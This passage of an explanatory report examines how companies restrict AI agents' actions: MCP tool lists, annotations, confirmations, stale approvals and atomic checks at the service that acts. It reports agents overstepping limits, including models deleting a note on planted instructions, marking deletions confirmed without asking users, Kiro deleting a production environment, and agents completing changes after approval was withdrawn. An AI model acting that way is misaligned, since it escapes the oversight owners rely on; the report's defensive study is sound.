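Companies often restrict agents without making an authorization decision. They might leave a tool out of the agent's list, label it destructive, tell the model not to use it, or add a confirmation dialog. Each of these can make an unwanted action less likely, but none determines whether the agent is authorized to perform it.

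In the repository example, the company could apply all four to sharing.

| Measure | What it does well | What applies it | What happens on another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sharing tool off the MCP tool list | Keeps the model from considering the tool | The server or gateway that produces the list | The screen, command, API and script still work |
| Label the tool destructive | Gives the harness a reason to ask first | The harness, if it uses the label | The other routes have no label |
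| Tell the model not to share without the owner's agreement | Covers any route the model might think of | The model, most of the time | The instruction still applies to this model, but not to other agents |
| Ask "are you sure?" in the sharing dialog | Catches slips | The code behind the dialog | The other routes don't ask |

### Listing a tool and calling it

An agent's harness discovers MCP tools by sending a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs, which the harness gives to the model. If the model chooses a tool, the harness sends a separate `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the input values. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server adapt the list to the credentials sent with the request, so the server can hide the sharing tool from an employee who may not share repositories.

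But an agent needs only a tool's name to call it, and it can learn that name without the current list. The harness may have kept an older copy of the list, a document or injected text may mention the tool, or the model may guess the name from similar tools. A server that checks permissions only when it produces the list could then run a tool it has hidden. The specification tells servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the design to developers. It is more explicit about identifiers such as a shopping basket's number. It warns that such a handle "is a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorization on every call, and the same reasoning applies to tool names.

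A server can fix this by applying its filter both when it lists tools and when it receives a call. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that works out which tools a caller's groups may use and lists only those. When a call arrives, the gateway works out the set again instead of trusting the name the model sent. If a tool is outside the set, the gateway returns "not found" to a request for its description and refuses any attempt to use it. Li, Wang and Manoharan's *Zero-Trust Authorization and Discovery for Enterprise MCP* (2026) also addresses server-side authorization together with a tool list filtered by permission.

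Checking every call can add very little delay. *SchemaCaps* (2026) presents a proxy that suspends a tool if an update may have expanded what the tool can do. The proxy hides the suspended tool from the model and also refuses calls to it. With its policy and input checks on, the proxy added an average of 0.47 milliseconds to each call on a small test machine, which is negligible compared with a language model's response time.

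Even with both checks, the filter decides only which tools a caller may use. Kumar, Wang and Manoharan (2026), in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication*, describe a gateway in production that leaves finer decisions to the services behind it. In the repository example, the gateway would decide whether the employee may use the sharing tool, and the hosting service would decide whether they may share this repository. A filter also can't remove a confidential field from a tool's result, because the decision about visibility is made before the result exists, as *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes filtering the tools before the model plans, then checking the content and effect of the request it produces.

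Hiding tools is still useful. Kumar and colleagues' gateway serves dozens of MCP servers, whose hundreds of tool descriptions would crowd the model's context, so it includes a search function that keeps the list of tools short. A model is also less likely to misuse a tool that isn't listed. However, the search may leave out a permitted tool that seems irrelevant to the task, so administrators should not treat the list as a record of anyone's permissions.

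Hiding a tool does not block other ways to achieve the same effect. Greenberg (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send an email. The company had not given the agent an email tool, so the agent wrote a script that sent the message through the employee's mail program. Forrester did not consider this a security violation because the agent used only access that the employee already had. That seems right if the company had just not provided an email tool yet. If the company had left the tool out to stop agents from sending email, it had not put that rule in any system that could enforce it.

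### Read-only and destructive labels

An MCP server can attach labels, called annotations, to its tools. `readOnlyHint` indicates that a tool changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` indicates that a tool's changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it. If a server sets neither, the defaults indicate that the tool makes changes and may be destructive.

The specification defines both labels as hints and requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. In a March post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) states that "They aren't enforcement" and recommends network controls or sandboxing for anyone who needs a guarantee. When developers first proposed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise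 was to let each client decide how much weight to give a label based on what it knows about the server.

The best use of a label is to decide when to ask the user. A harness might run a trusted server's read-only tools without asking, but show the user a list of files before calling a tool that deletes them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) explains that mislabeling a dangerous tool as harmless may let it bypass a permission rule, while the opposite mistake usually causes an unnecessary prompt or block. The cautious defaults are therefore sensible, if the harness follows them.

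Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced how 41 open-source products handle an ordinary MCP call by default. Of these, 25 were applications and 16 were toolkits for building agents. In 39 of the products, labeling the call destructive made no difference, because the product either always asked for confirmation or never did. Only Codex CLI used annotations to decide whether to ask about a destructive call, while Qwen Code left the decision to a language model.

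### Instructions to the model

An instruction such as "do not share a repository without its owner's agreement" covers more than hiding or labelling a tool does, because it describes an effect. It applies to all five routes, including the script that nobody remembered to list. It also takes very little effort to write, and the model can apply it to situations its author didn't foresee.

As Surapani and colleagues noted, a model follows such an instruction only with some probability. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) argues that a model therefore cannot meet the requirements of a design that trusts no component by default. The instruction also affects only the models that receive it, so it has no effect on a second agent if the first agent passes along part of the task without repeating the instruction.

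Yao and colleagues tested how readily models act on other people's instructions. They asked agents to delete one note, but planted text in the list of notes that told the agent to delete a second one. Some versions presented this text as a message from the account's owner or as a routine rule. Four of the five models together deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs, ranging from 10 to 215 of 240 runs per model. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never deleted it. All five were low-cost models. The test doesn't measure how well a prohibition works, because nobody had explicitly forbidden the second deletion, but it does show that the choice of model can matter a great deal when the model's judgment is the only protection.

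### Confirmations that nobody gives

A confirmation prompt gives a person the chance to approve an action before it happens. It is much stronger than a hint if the system waits for the answer and proceeds only if the person approves. Asking the requester "are you sure?" checks that they intend the action, while asking someone else to agree, such as the repository's owner, can be part of the authorization decision itself.

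A confirmation prompt protects an action only on the routes that include the prompt. With MCP, the harness can prompt the user before it sends a call, or the server can prompt the user through the harness. The specification recommends keeping a person in the loop, but it doesn't require either prompt.

Yao and colleagues found that products and servers often leave confirmation to each other. Of the 41 products, 32 had no approval step by default, including all 16 toolkits, whose developers generally expect application builders to add one. An estimated 90 percent of destructive tools on servers also had no confirmation step. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation by default, on the grounds that clients ask before destructive calls.

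Even a server that does ask may not get an answer from a person. The researchers found 168 tools that ask the user by default before a destructive action. When the harness cannot pass the question on to the user, 38 of these tools refuse to act, 30 go ahead anyway, and 100 accept a confirmation value that the model can supply. In the test with the planted text, one version of the server required this value for a deletion. Even when the planted text didn't mention the value, 127 of 169 attempts at the unwanted deletion succeeded because the model had set it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ignored the planted text. But in 135 of 160 runs, its first call marked the deletion that the user had requested as confirmed, without asking the user.

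A confirmation can also disappear between two versions of the same product. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an organisation can set individual tools in some of Claude's connectors to "ask" or "blocked". In certain desktop app sessions, "blocked" still works, but "ask" never reaches Claude Code, which applies the session's ordinary permission rules instead. An administrator who chose "ask" as a milder form of "blocked" would therefore get a restriction that depends on where the employee opens the agent.

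### SharePoint's Restricted View

SharePoint, Microsoft's service for storing company files, has a permission level called Restricted View that lets people read a document in a browser but not download it. In 2025, the security company Pen Test Partners reported an assessment in which this limit did not apply to Copilot.

The testers had found a file that appeared to contain passwords. SharePoint blocked them from opening or downloading it, and in this case they couldn't view it in the browser either. Pen Test Partners explained that SharePoint's permission model still entitled the testers to see the text. When they asked a Copilot agent for the file, it printed the contents, including passwords that opened an encrypted spreadsheet stored beside it. They could also copy the text from the chat.

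Office 365 IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) replied that Copilot can reach only data the user's account can already reach, and suggested that the site probably had a policy against downloads. If so, Copilot did not raise anyone's privileges. But the organisation presumably chose the restriction to limit what people could do with the file, and Copilot provided the text without that limit.

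Whether authorization was inconsistent depends on what the policy was meant to control. If it was meant to control reading, the account had permission and the browser wrongly refused access. If it was meant to control taking a copy, the browser applied the rule and Copilot didn't. A later laboratory test by Pen Test Partners shows the second problem more clearly, because the browser displayed a restricted document but blocked copying and downloading.

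That block mainly makes copying slow, since, as the testers noted, anyone who can read a page can copy it out with pen and paper. The effort may be enough to deter a person with one long document. But if a company adds an assistant that returns the text in copyable form, most of that effort disappears, and a restriction that relies on inconvenience can become almost useless.

Attaching the restriction to the file would be better, but this works only if every assistant enforces it. Microsoft compared Copilot with three rival products on an encrypted file whose settings restricted text extraction while the file was open. The restriction stopped Copilot from processing the file, but two of the rivals extracted and summarised the text anyway, and the third had no access to the file. Microsoft sells Copilot and chose the tests, so this is weak evidence about which product is safest, but it illustrates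 that a restriction on a file depends on the software that opens it.

### Amazon's Kiro and the second reviewer

In mid-December 2025, a feature that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending went down in one of the company's 39 regions. According to The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. An Amazon spokesperson confirmed the interruption to Reuters but said it affected a single cost-management service, not AWS generally.

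In the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Changes of this kind normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved did not require it, so by this account the usual review did not apply to the agent's changes.

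Amazon disputes the emphasis on AI. It blames misconfigured access controls and says such an incident could happen with any developer tool. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorization by default before taking any action, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The newspaper reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

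These accounts disagree about what to blame but are compatible on the second reviewer. Amazon says it has added mandatory peer review for production access, which suggests that the earlier review was a working practice or covered only some kinds of access. Kiro's own prompt was no substitute for that review because it goes to the person running the agent, who may share the agent's mistaken view of the problem. A colleague might see that deleting the environment would interrupt a service.

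Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the incident is a good reason to enforce the review in the production system itself. If a person with the same permissions could have made the same change from a terminal, a better prompt in Kiro would not have prevented it.

### A deletion that waits a day

Delays are harder to classify than confirmations. Suppose a dashboard waits a day before deleting a storage volume, and anyone on the team can cancel the deletion during that time. An API request from the same person deletes the volume at once, much as Railway's API did before the PocketOS incident. It is unclear whether that person has permission to delete the volume immediately.

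Colleagues can cancel only the request made in the dashboard. Because the two requests have different effects, consistency alone doesn't require the same decision on both. The company has to decide whether its policy allows this person an immediate deletion at all.

One way to decide is to ask whether the person could openly skip the delay. If the dashboard has a "delete now" button that they may use freely, the delay only protects them from their own mistakes, and they can give up that protection. But if the delay gives colleagues time to object or an investigator time to preserve evidence, it protects other people, and the person has no right to waive it. The permission then covers only a deletion that others can cancel, so nobody has authorized the immediate deletion that the API performs.

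This test is harder to apply to an agent because the right to waive a delay may belong to the user alone. An employee who is allowed to press "delete now" has not necessarily allowed an agent to press it. The delay could reasonably be a convenience for the employee but a condition of the agent's permission. In that case, the agent's requests should wait a day through every interface unless the employee personally waives the delay.

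Delays can also cause harm. A company that has accidentally published a password needs to remove it immediately, so urgent deletion needs a separate permission with its own approval. A delay doesn't protect anything if nobody learns about the pending deletion in time to stop it. The delay also has to come before the action takes effect, as when a mail service holds a message for an hour before sending it.

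### Moving the safeguard to the sink

If a permission requires a delay or a second person's agreement, the company should enforce that requirement at the sink, the service that carries out the action. Greenberg argues for this in the case of email, where the check has to happen in the mail service because scripts and signed-in browsers bypass the gateway.

For the repository, the permission database could store a request to add Dana as a reader without applying it, then send the owner a description of the change through a channel the agent doesn't control. It would add Dana only if the owner agreed, so no answer would count as a refusal. The owner would get the same question whichever route the agent used.

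The separate channel is important. Yao and colleagues calculated the effects of several changes to the MCP products and tools in their sample. They paired each destructive tool with each of the 25 applications and worked out whether a person would have to approve a call. They also worked out how often users would be asked about harmless tools.

| Change | Destructive pairs with no approval | Destructive pairs the server refuses | Harmless pairs where the user gets a question |
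|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless a label marks the tool safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses without an answer | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

The last row is the closest to a safeguard at the sink. It eliminates unapproved calls, but 71 percent of the pairs end in a refusal because most applications can't relay the approval request to the user. A few servers avoid this problem by asking through their own channel, such as an approval web page, which works whatever application the agent runs in. The figures count combinations of products and tools, not how often people use them, and adding seven closed-source applications would lower the current unapproved share to 47.5 percent.

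A safeguard at the sink may also make the user answer the same question twice. In some of the refused pairs, the application had obtained the user's approval but the server had no way to detect it. Yao and colleagues suggest letting an application declare that it obtains human approval. That would reduce duplicate questions, but a script could send the same declaration, so the server would need proof of the application's identity and preferably evidence that a person had approved the specific action.

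### Approving without reading

The most serious objection to confirmations is that people stop reading them. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026), an MCP maintainer lists repeated consent prompts among users' biggest complaints. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing Enterprise-Managed MCP Authorization in Keycloak* warns of "consent fatigue", in which people approve requests blindly. Both are mainly about permission to connect to a service, and neither measures how often people approve without reading. But the worry applies at least as strongly to prompts about individual actions, which can appear far more often.

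Yao and colleagues' third row shows how the problem could arise. Asking users about every tool that lacks a reassuring label would cut unapproved destructive pairs to 5.4 percent, but users would also get questions in 82.6 percent of the harmless pairs, up from 32.5 percent. If they learned that the right answer is nearly always yes, they might approve destructive requests too. A person who approves everything provides no more protection than the automatic approval in HarnessSecurity-Bench, under which nearly every attack succeeded.

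This is a strong argument against asking often, but not for keeping the question on one screen. A sink can ask for confirmation less often than a harness because it has better information about what is at stake. The permission database can distinguish a request that would add a reader to a confidential repository from one that only repeats an existing permission, and it needs to ask only about the first. It can also describe the effect, "Dana will be able to read the billing code", which is easier to judge than a command. And it can send the question to the repository's owner, who may see two such requests a month, instead of to an employee who has been approving the agent's commands all afternoon.

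Many actions shouldn't trigger a confirmation prompt. If the policy forbids sharing a repository outside the company, the database should refuse, because a prompt would let whoever is at the keyboard override the rule. For reversible actions that are usually legitimate, such as deleting an old test volume, a delay may be better than a prompt. The user then only has to act if the deletion was a mistake, and somebody has a day to notice.

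## When a permission goes stale or actions combine across interfaces

An agent can cause an effect that nobody authorized even when a company checks every route, recognises each action correctly and uses the right person's permissions. The argument's fourth premise is that the authorization decision still holds when the effect occurs. It fails if a relevant fact changes after the check. Less obviously, it also fails when an action that is harmless by itself completes something forbidden that the agent began on another interface.

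### The repository behind the name

Suppose the owner of the billing repository agrees at noon that Dana may read it, and the company records an approval to share "billing" with Dana. At 12:05 an administrator archives that repository and gives its name to a new repository that holds payroll code. At 12:10 the agent uses the approval. The sharing command looks up "billing", finds the new repository and gives Dana access to the payroll code.

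Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, describe the classic version, in which a privileged program checks a file by its path name and then opens whatever file has that name a moment later. Somebody who changes what the name refers to in between can redirect the program to a file it never checked. Their definition also fits the repository. Let B(a, s) be the object that action a refers to in state s. If the check happens in state s₁ and the action in state s₂, the flaw occurs when

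s₁ ≠ s₂ and B(a, s₁) ≠ B(a, s₂).

The usual fix is to replace the name early with an identifier that can't change. If the approval covers repository number 4127 instead of the name "billing", the agent can't use it to share the payroll code. But a permanent number doesn't help if the owner withdraws consent at 12:05, or if a colleague adds customers' passwords to repository 4127 before Dana gets access. The approval still refers to the right repository, but the owner's reasons for giving it may no longer apply.

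Agents tend to lengthen the gap because a language model needs time to choose its next step. A browser agent looks at a page, reasons for several seconds and then clicks on a page that may have changed. Jiang and colleagues cite the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement that loads late can cover the spot an agent has decided to click. They found such flaws widespread across ten open-source browser agents. Their fix monitors the page while the model plans and cancels the action if a relevant part has changed. This shortens the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second but cannot close it, because agents have no standard way to freeze a web page while acting.

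*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this gap in agents and used 66 tasks. Its three defences together reduced the rate of such flaws from 12 to 8 percent of executed runs. A survey of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), listed only that study and the one on browser agents under this heading.

### Approvals that outlasted what people had approved

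Software vendors have already had to fix stale approvals in shipped products. Cursor, the coding agent in the PocketOS case, asked users to approve each MCP server listed in a project's configuration file. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name, not its contents. A collaborator could therefore change the command under an approved name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking again. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

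OpenClaw, another agent product, had a similar problem with scripts. A user could approve a command that ran a particular script file, but GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) explains that the approval did not cover the file's contents. Somebody could rewrite the script after the approval without changing the command.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about approvals in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all the reported flaws. In five of the advisories, an approval stayed in effect after something it depended on had changed. In one of these, OpenClaw queued an action and carried it out after an operator had tightened the policy.

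In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did, and nothing changed between the approval and the action. For example, Claude Code let a user approve a fixed version of a plugin, but could then run the latest code from a branch with the same name. These 12 are failures of the second premise, though a user would find it hard to tell the two groups apart, because in both somebody agreed to one thing and the agent did another.

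The advisories show that the problem occurs in practice but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose how to classify them.

### Whether the agent notices

An agent could in principle protect against stale approvals by checking again before it acts. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five models on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to a service. The prompt told the agent to make a change only while the approval and its original conditions still held. Partway through each task, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents received no signal, some received a notice, and some had a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorized change.

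| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused to answer some of the requests. The results without a signal make the models look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 cases the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, the agent could have discovered it with its ordinary tools for reading the service, but GPT still made the unauthorized change in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

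The notice worked very well for the three strongest models, so they could follow the rule once they knew it applied. The status tool helped only if the model used it, which GPT did after the change in 34 of its 36 runs and Sonnet did in 12. A company should therefore tell its agents about withdrawn approvals whenever it can. But it can't rely on this alone, because an owner may withdraw an approval after the agent's last check.

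### Checking and acting in one step

Moving the second check from the agent to ordinary software solves only part of the problem. Suppose a program confirms the owner's approval at 12:10:00 and asks the database to add Dana one second later. The owner can withdraw the approval in between. Santos-Grueiro tested this arrangement with approvals in one service and the protected record in another. The recheck stopped every change whose approval was already gone, but the change went through in all 15 runs where the owner withdrew the approval just after the recheck.

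The sink therefore has to check the approval and make the change atomically, as one indivisible step. A database can do this by locking the relevant records, confirming the approval, making the change and releasing the lock. In tests on three systems that worked this way, all authorized changes succeeded and no unauthorized ones did.

This is harder if the approval and the repository's permissions are in different services, since neither can lock the other's records. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service confirms the approval and issues a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permission for the exact change. The permission database uses up the reservation in the same step that adds Dana. But a reservation can outlast the approval it came from. If reservations last ten seconds, Dana could gain access roughly ten seconds after the owner has changed their mind. That seems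 acceptable for most repositories, but a company that needs withdrawal to take effect immediately would have to coordinate the two services more closely.

The sink must also check that the facts it relies on all concern the same approval. Suppose the owner approves Dana's access at version 7 of the permission record. Somebody then edits the record, creating version 8, and the owner approves the access again but later withdraws this second approval. The first approval remains in force. If the sink checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval matches the current version, the first approval passes one check, the withdrawn approval passes the other, and the sink wrongly adds Dana. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval that meets every condition. He demonstrated the mistake only in cases he constructed, so it may be rare.

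Strict checks also refuse legitimate work. In one test, 16 programs tried to change the same record at once, each with an approval for its current version. One succeeded and created a new version, so the sink refused the other 15. An approval tied to the whole record also lapses when somebody edits an irrelevant detail. Tying it only to the facts that matter avoids many of these refusals. In nine cases, this narrower condition let work proceed where a harmless change elsewhere in the service would have caused a refusal. But if the designer leaves out a fact that matters, the sink can accept a stale approval.

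### A confidential read followed by an outside message

As the email to a stranger showed, an agent that may both read the billing code and write to outsiders can leak the code without exceeding either permission. The two steps can also use different interfaces, as when the agent opens the code in a browser and then uses an MCP tool to send part of it to an outside consultant. Together the actions disclose what the policy protects, even though no fact has changed since either decision.

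A check that considers each action separately has no good place to stop this. The read has no outside recipient. The message has one, but nothing in the request shows where its text came from. Refusing all confidential reads or all outside messages would prevent the disclosure along with a great deal of ordinary work. If r is the read and m is the message, the policy has to decide about three effects:

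r, m and disclose(r, m).

An agent can disclose information by reading it in a browser and then sending it in a message through an MCP server. Neither action is a disclosure by itself, so the system has to detect the disclosure from a history of the agent's actions across every interface. If the browser and the server keep separate records, neither record will show it.

Zhu and Wang handle this case with labels. When the agent reads a confidential document, the system returns a reference to the contents and labels that reference confidential. The translator for messages records which references each message uses. If a message to an outsider uses a confidential reference, the system adds a disclosure to the list of effects, and the policy must allow both the message and the disclosure. The decision is the same whether the agent reads through the browser and sends through MCP or reads through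 an API and sends from the command line.

The label has to survive every step between the read and the message. Losing it does the same damage as omitting the recipient from a translation. Zheng and Yang prove in *CONTINUITY* (2026) that a later check that depends on the missing field must either refuse every request that lacks it or risk allowing one that should be refused. A single connector that passes on text without its label can therefore undo the tracking on all the others.

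Language models make this especially difficult because a model can read the code and later describe it in its own words, without using any labelled reference. The system could treat everything the model writes after a confidential read as confidential, but then the agent couldn't tell the consultant that a meeting has moved. Zhu and Wang's rule also doesn't cover clipboards, screenshots, shared files or encoded text, which they say need their own rules or a stronger system for tracking information. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent may also learn from a refused read that a record exists and then mention the record in a message, although no labelled data has moved.

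### From request to receipt

Zhu and Wang's protocol protects against stale approvals and includes this check on combinations. Suppose the agent uses the sharing dialog to give Dana read access to the billing repository. The protocol handles this in five steps.

1. **Translate.** The dialog's translator converts the request into a canonical effect.
2. **Decide.** The policy compares that effect with the employee's current grant, a record of what the agent may do and until when. It also looks through the history of completed effects for forbidden combinations.
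3. **Issue a ticket.** If the answer is "allow", the system issues a ticket that records the requester, the task, the effect, the grant, the route and the sink. The ticket also records the current version of the permission record, the repository to which the name "billing" refers, and the history so far. The system keeps its own copy, so the agent cannot invent a ticket.
4. **Check again at the sink.** Just before the change, the system translates the request again and compares every item on the ticket with the current facts. If they all match and the policy still allows the effect, the sink uses up the ticket and adds Dana in one atomic step.
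5. **Match the receipt.** The sink returns a receipt with the ticket, the effect and the state before and after the change. The system reports success only if these details agree with what it approved.

If an administrator renames the payroll repository "billing" after step 3, the ticket no longer matches in step 4, and the database rejects the change. The agent can request a new ticket, but the policy check then applies to the payroll repository, whose owner has not agreed.

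If no receipt arrives, the database may still have made the change and lost its connection before replying, so Zhu and Wang report the outcome as unknown instead of failed. Adding Dana twice would do no harm, but an agent that wrongly believed a payment had failed might pay again through another interface. All tickets for one logical request therefore share an identifier, which the sink accepts only once, whichever route the agent uses. *AID-Guard* (2026) applies a similar rule to outside providers. When it is unclear whether an effect occurred, the system doesn't retry or grant new authority until the provider can confirm the outcome and rule out a late delivery of the first request.

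### One answer, two tickets

Suppose the agent gets a ticket through the dialog and then tries to use it with the sharing command. The policy reaches the same decision on both requests because they have the same effect. But the ticket records the dialog as its route, so the sink rejects the command and cancels the ticket. The agent then has to request a new ticket for the command, which it will get if nothing else has changed.

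The policy covers an effect, while the ticket authorizes one particular way of causing it. The dialog might state the access level explicitly while the command relies on a default, or the two might use different software to write to the database. Zhu and Wang don't want an approval prepared for one set of defaults to apply automatically to another. Cancelling the ticket also leaves a clear record that the agent changed routes, which may help an investigator.

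Binding tickets to routes is very valuable in a system that checks a request only once, because a token from the dialog might otherwise approve a command that nobody had examined. In the full protocol it is a sensible extra precaution, but it adds less. The sink already translates the command again and compares its effect with the ticket, so a command with a visibly different effect would fail anyway. Binding also can't make up for a bad translator, because if the command's translator gets the default wrong, it will make the same mistake when the agent asks for a new ticket.

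### The 1,732 scenarios

Zhu and Wang also ran the full protocol on the 1,732 constructed scenarios on which one shared policy scored 83.1 percent. That policy, which lacks the ticket's further checks, got every scenario right in four categories and every scenario wrong in three.

| Scenario | Number | Expected result | Shared policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | 480 | Allow | Correct |
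| Forbidden action | 480 | Refuse | Correct |
| Forbidden action attempted on another interface | 384 | Refuse | Correct |
| Request through an unregistered interface | 96 | Refuse | Correct |
| Ticket moved to another route | 96 | Require a new ticket | Wrong |
| State changed after the decision | 96 | Refuse | Wrong |
| Forbidden combination across interfaces | 100 | Refuse | Wrong |

The shared policy got 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios right, and the full protocol got all of them right. The graphical guard got 576 right, or 33.3 percent, but that score overstates how well it works because 480 of those scenarios involved permitted actions. A system with no checks would have scored 27.7 percent by allowing every action.

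The 96 route switches count as errors only for somebody who already accepts that a ticket should work on one route. In those scenarios the effect was permitted, and the full protocol eventually allowed it too, after issuing a new ticket. Without them, the shared policy's score is

1,440 / (1,732 − 96) = 1,440 / 1,636 ≈ 88.0 percent.

The remaining 196 errors are more serious, since in each of them the shared policy allowed something it should have refused.

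The full protocol's perfect score shows that its rules can work together in running software, but little beyond that. The expected results follow those same rules, so any correct implementation would get them all right. The tests also ran on a simulated system, with no language model choosing the actions.

A separate set of 168 tests interfered with requests between the ticket and the receipt. In 132, the experiment changed the state, swapped a detail or let the grant expire, and the sink made no change. In 24, the agent tried to repeat a completed request, through another interface in half of them, but never caused a second effect. In the last 12, the sink made the change but its receipt was missing, and the system correctly reported the outcome as unknown.

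### A payment that changes after approval

A request can also change on its way to the sink, even when nothing else has changed. Zheng and Yang describe a payment to a merchant identified by an alias, a short name that stands for a bank account. A gateway approves the payment to the alias, and a second component, the adapter, then replaces the alias with an account number. A faulty or compromised adapter can insert an attacker's account instead.

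Later checks may all pass. A list of permitted tools allows the operation because it is still a payment. The adapter's signature is genuine, but it shows only which component produced the request. If the system issues a permit after the adapter has produced the request, the permit matches the attacker's account.

Zheng and Yang's system therefore requires evidence for the replacement itself. A trusted directory signs a statement that the alias belongs to the account, and a verifier compares this statement with the request before and after the adapter changed it. The adapter can't forge the directory's signature, but if the directory is wrong, the system will send the money to the wrong account.

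They tested this and other faults in 2,560 simulated attacks. The strongest incomplete configuration checked the policy at the gateway and issued a permit for the exact final action, but did not check how the request had changed in between. It let harmful effects through in 65.6 percent of the attacks. The full system stopped all the attacks and completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which required replacing an alias.

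The 65.6 percent mostly reflects how many kinds of fault the configuration couldn't detect. Zheng and Yang combined 32 kinds of fault with four kinds of work, such as payments and email, and ran 20 variations of each of the 128 combinations. The incomplete configuration failed on 84 of the combinations, or 65.6 percent. Every attack also began with a model already trying to do harm. The figure is good evidence that two sensible checks can leave a large gap between them, but it doesn't estimate how many real attacks would succeed.

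### Paths that the guarantee leaves out

Both systems' strong guarantees hold only under conditions that their designers state. Zhu and Wang give a counterexample for each of their nine assumptions, and several would bring back the failures that the protocol is meant to prevent. For example, if the second check reads the repository's name from an outdated cached copy, it will not detect that "billing" now refers to the payroll code. If the sink doesn't use up a ticket and make the change in one step, two processes can both find the ticket unused and each make the change.

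The most important assumption is still that the list of routes matches the deployed system. If the agent can reach the sink through an unlisted software library, tickets and receipts don't help, because the agent never requests one.

Zheng and Yang prove that if an agent can cause a protected kind of effect by any path that avoids the final check, the guarantee fails for that whole class of effects, however well the check works on other paths, because an attacker can choose the open path. They also removed 17 protections from their system one at a time. Opening a path around the final check let through 24 of the 128 combinations of fault and work, and no other removal let through more.

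The proposition covers a class of effects, not the whole system. Email, a web request and a terminal command can all send data out of a company, so one unguarded terminal with network access defeats a guarantee about disclosure, even if every email passes the check. A guarantee about payments could still hold if the terminal cannot reach the payment service. When a company finds a missing route, Zhu and Wang's protocol requires a new version of the list. All outstanding tickets then lapse because they refer to the old version, so the agent cannot use old approvals under the new list. This happens only after somebody has found the route.

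## Where to place the policy check

There are five places where a company can check requests to share its repositories. It can build the check into the resource itself, which here means the permission database or the service directly in front of it. It can also put the check in a gateway between the agent and its tools, in the agent's harness, or in the operating system and network around the agent. Finally, it can limit the credential the agent presents. The best place depends on how much information about the request is available there and how easily an agent can bypass the check and still reach the repository.

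### What each place sees and misses

A check at the resource covers every request to change the permission record, including one from a forgotten script. It can also read the current record, but it may not have access to the user's identity or the agent's task. If the check fails, the change normally fails too, since both run in the same service. The service's developers maintain the check. For a hosted service, they work for a supplier, which may not offer the rule the company wants.

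A gateway receives structured tool calls, so it can read the tool's name, the arguments and the caller's identity. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for controlling agents' actions and lists what a gateway misses: direct web requests, database connections, local files and shell commands. A gateway also doesn't receive the user's original request unless other software passes it on. The company's own security or platform team usually runs the gateway. Errico wants tool calls to fail if the gateway is unavailable, rather than go through unchecked. That is right for the gateway's own traffic, but during an outage, an agent whose sharing tool has stopped responding may well try the terminal next, which the gateway doesn't check.

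The harness has the most information, including the user's request, the conversation and the agent's earlier steps. Developers can add a check there as a hook, which is code that the harness runs before each tool call. The hook doesn't cover tools added without it or the actions of programs that the agent starts. If the check fails, the harness can refuse or continue, depending on its settings, and Errico recommends refusing. The agent's developers maintain the hook. Customers of a hosted assistant can't change its harness, so Errico asks vendors to offer a hook that waits for the customer's decision before any tool runs.

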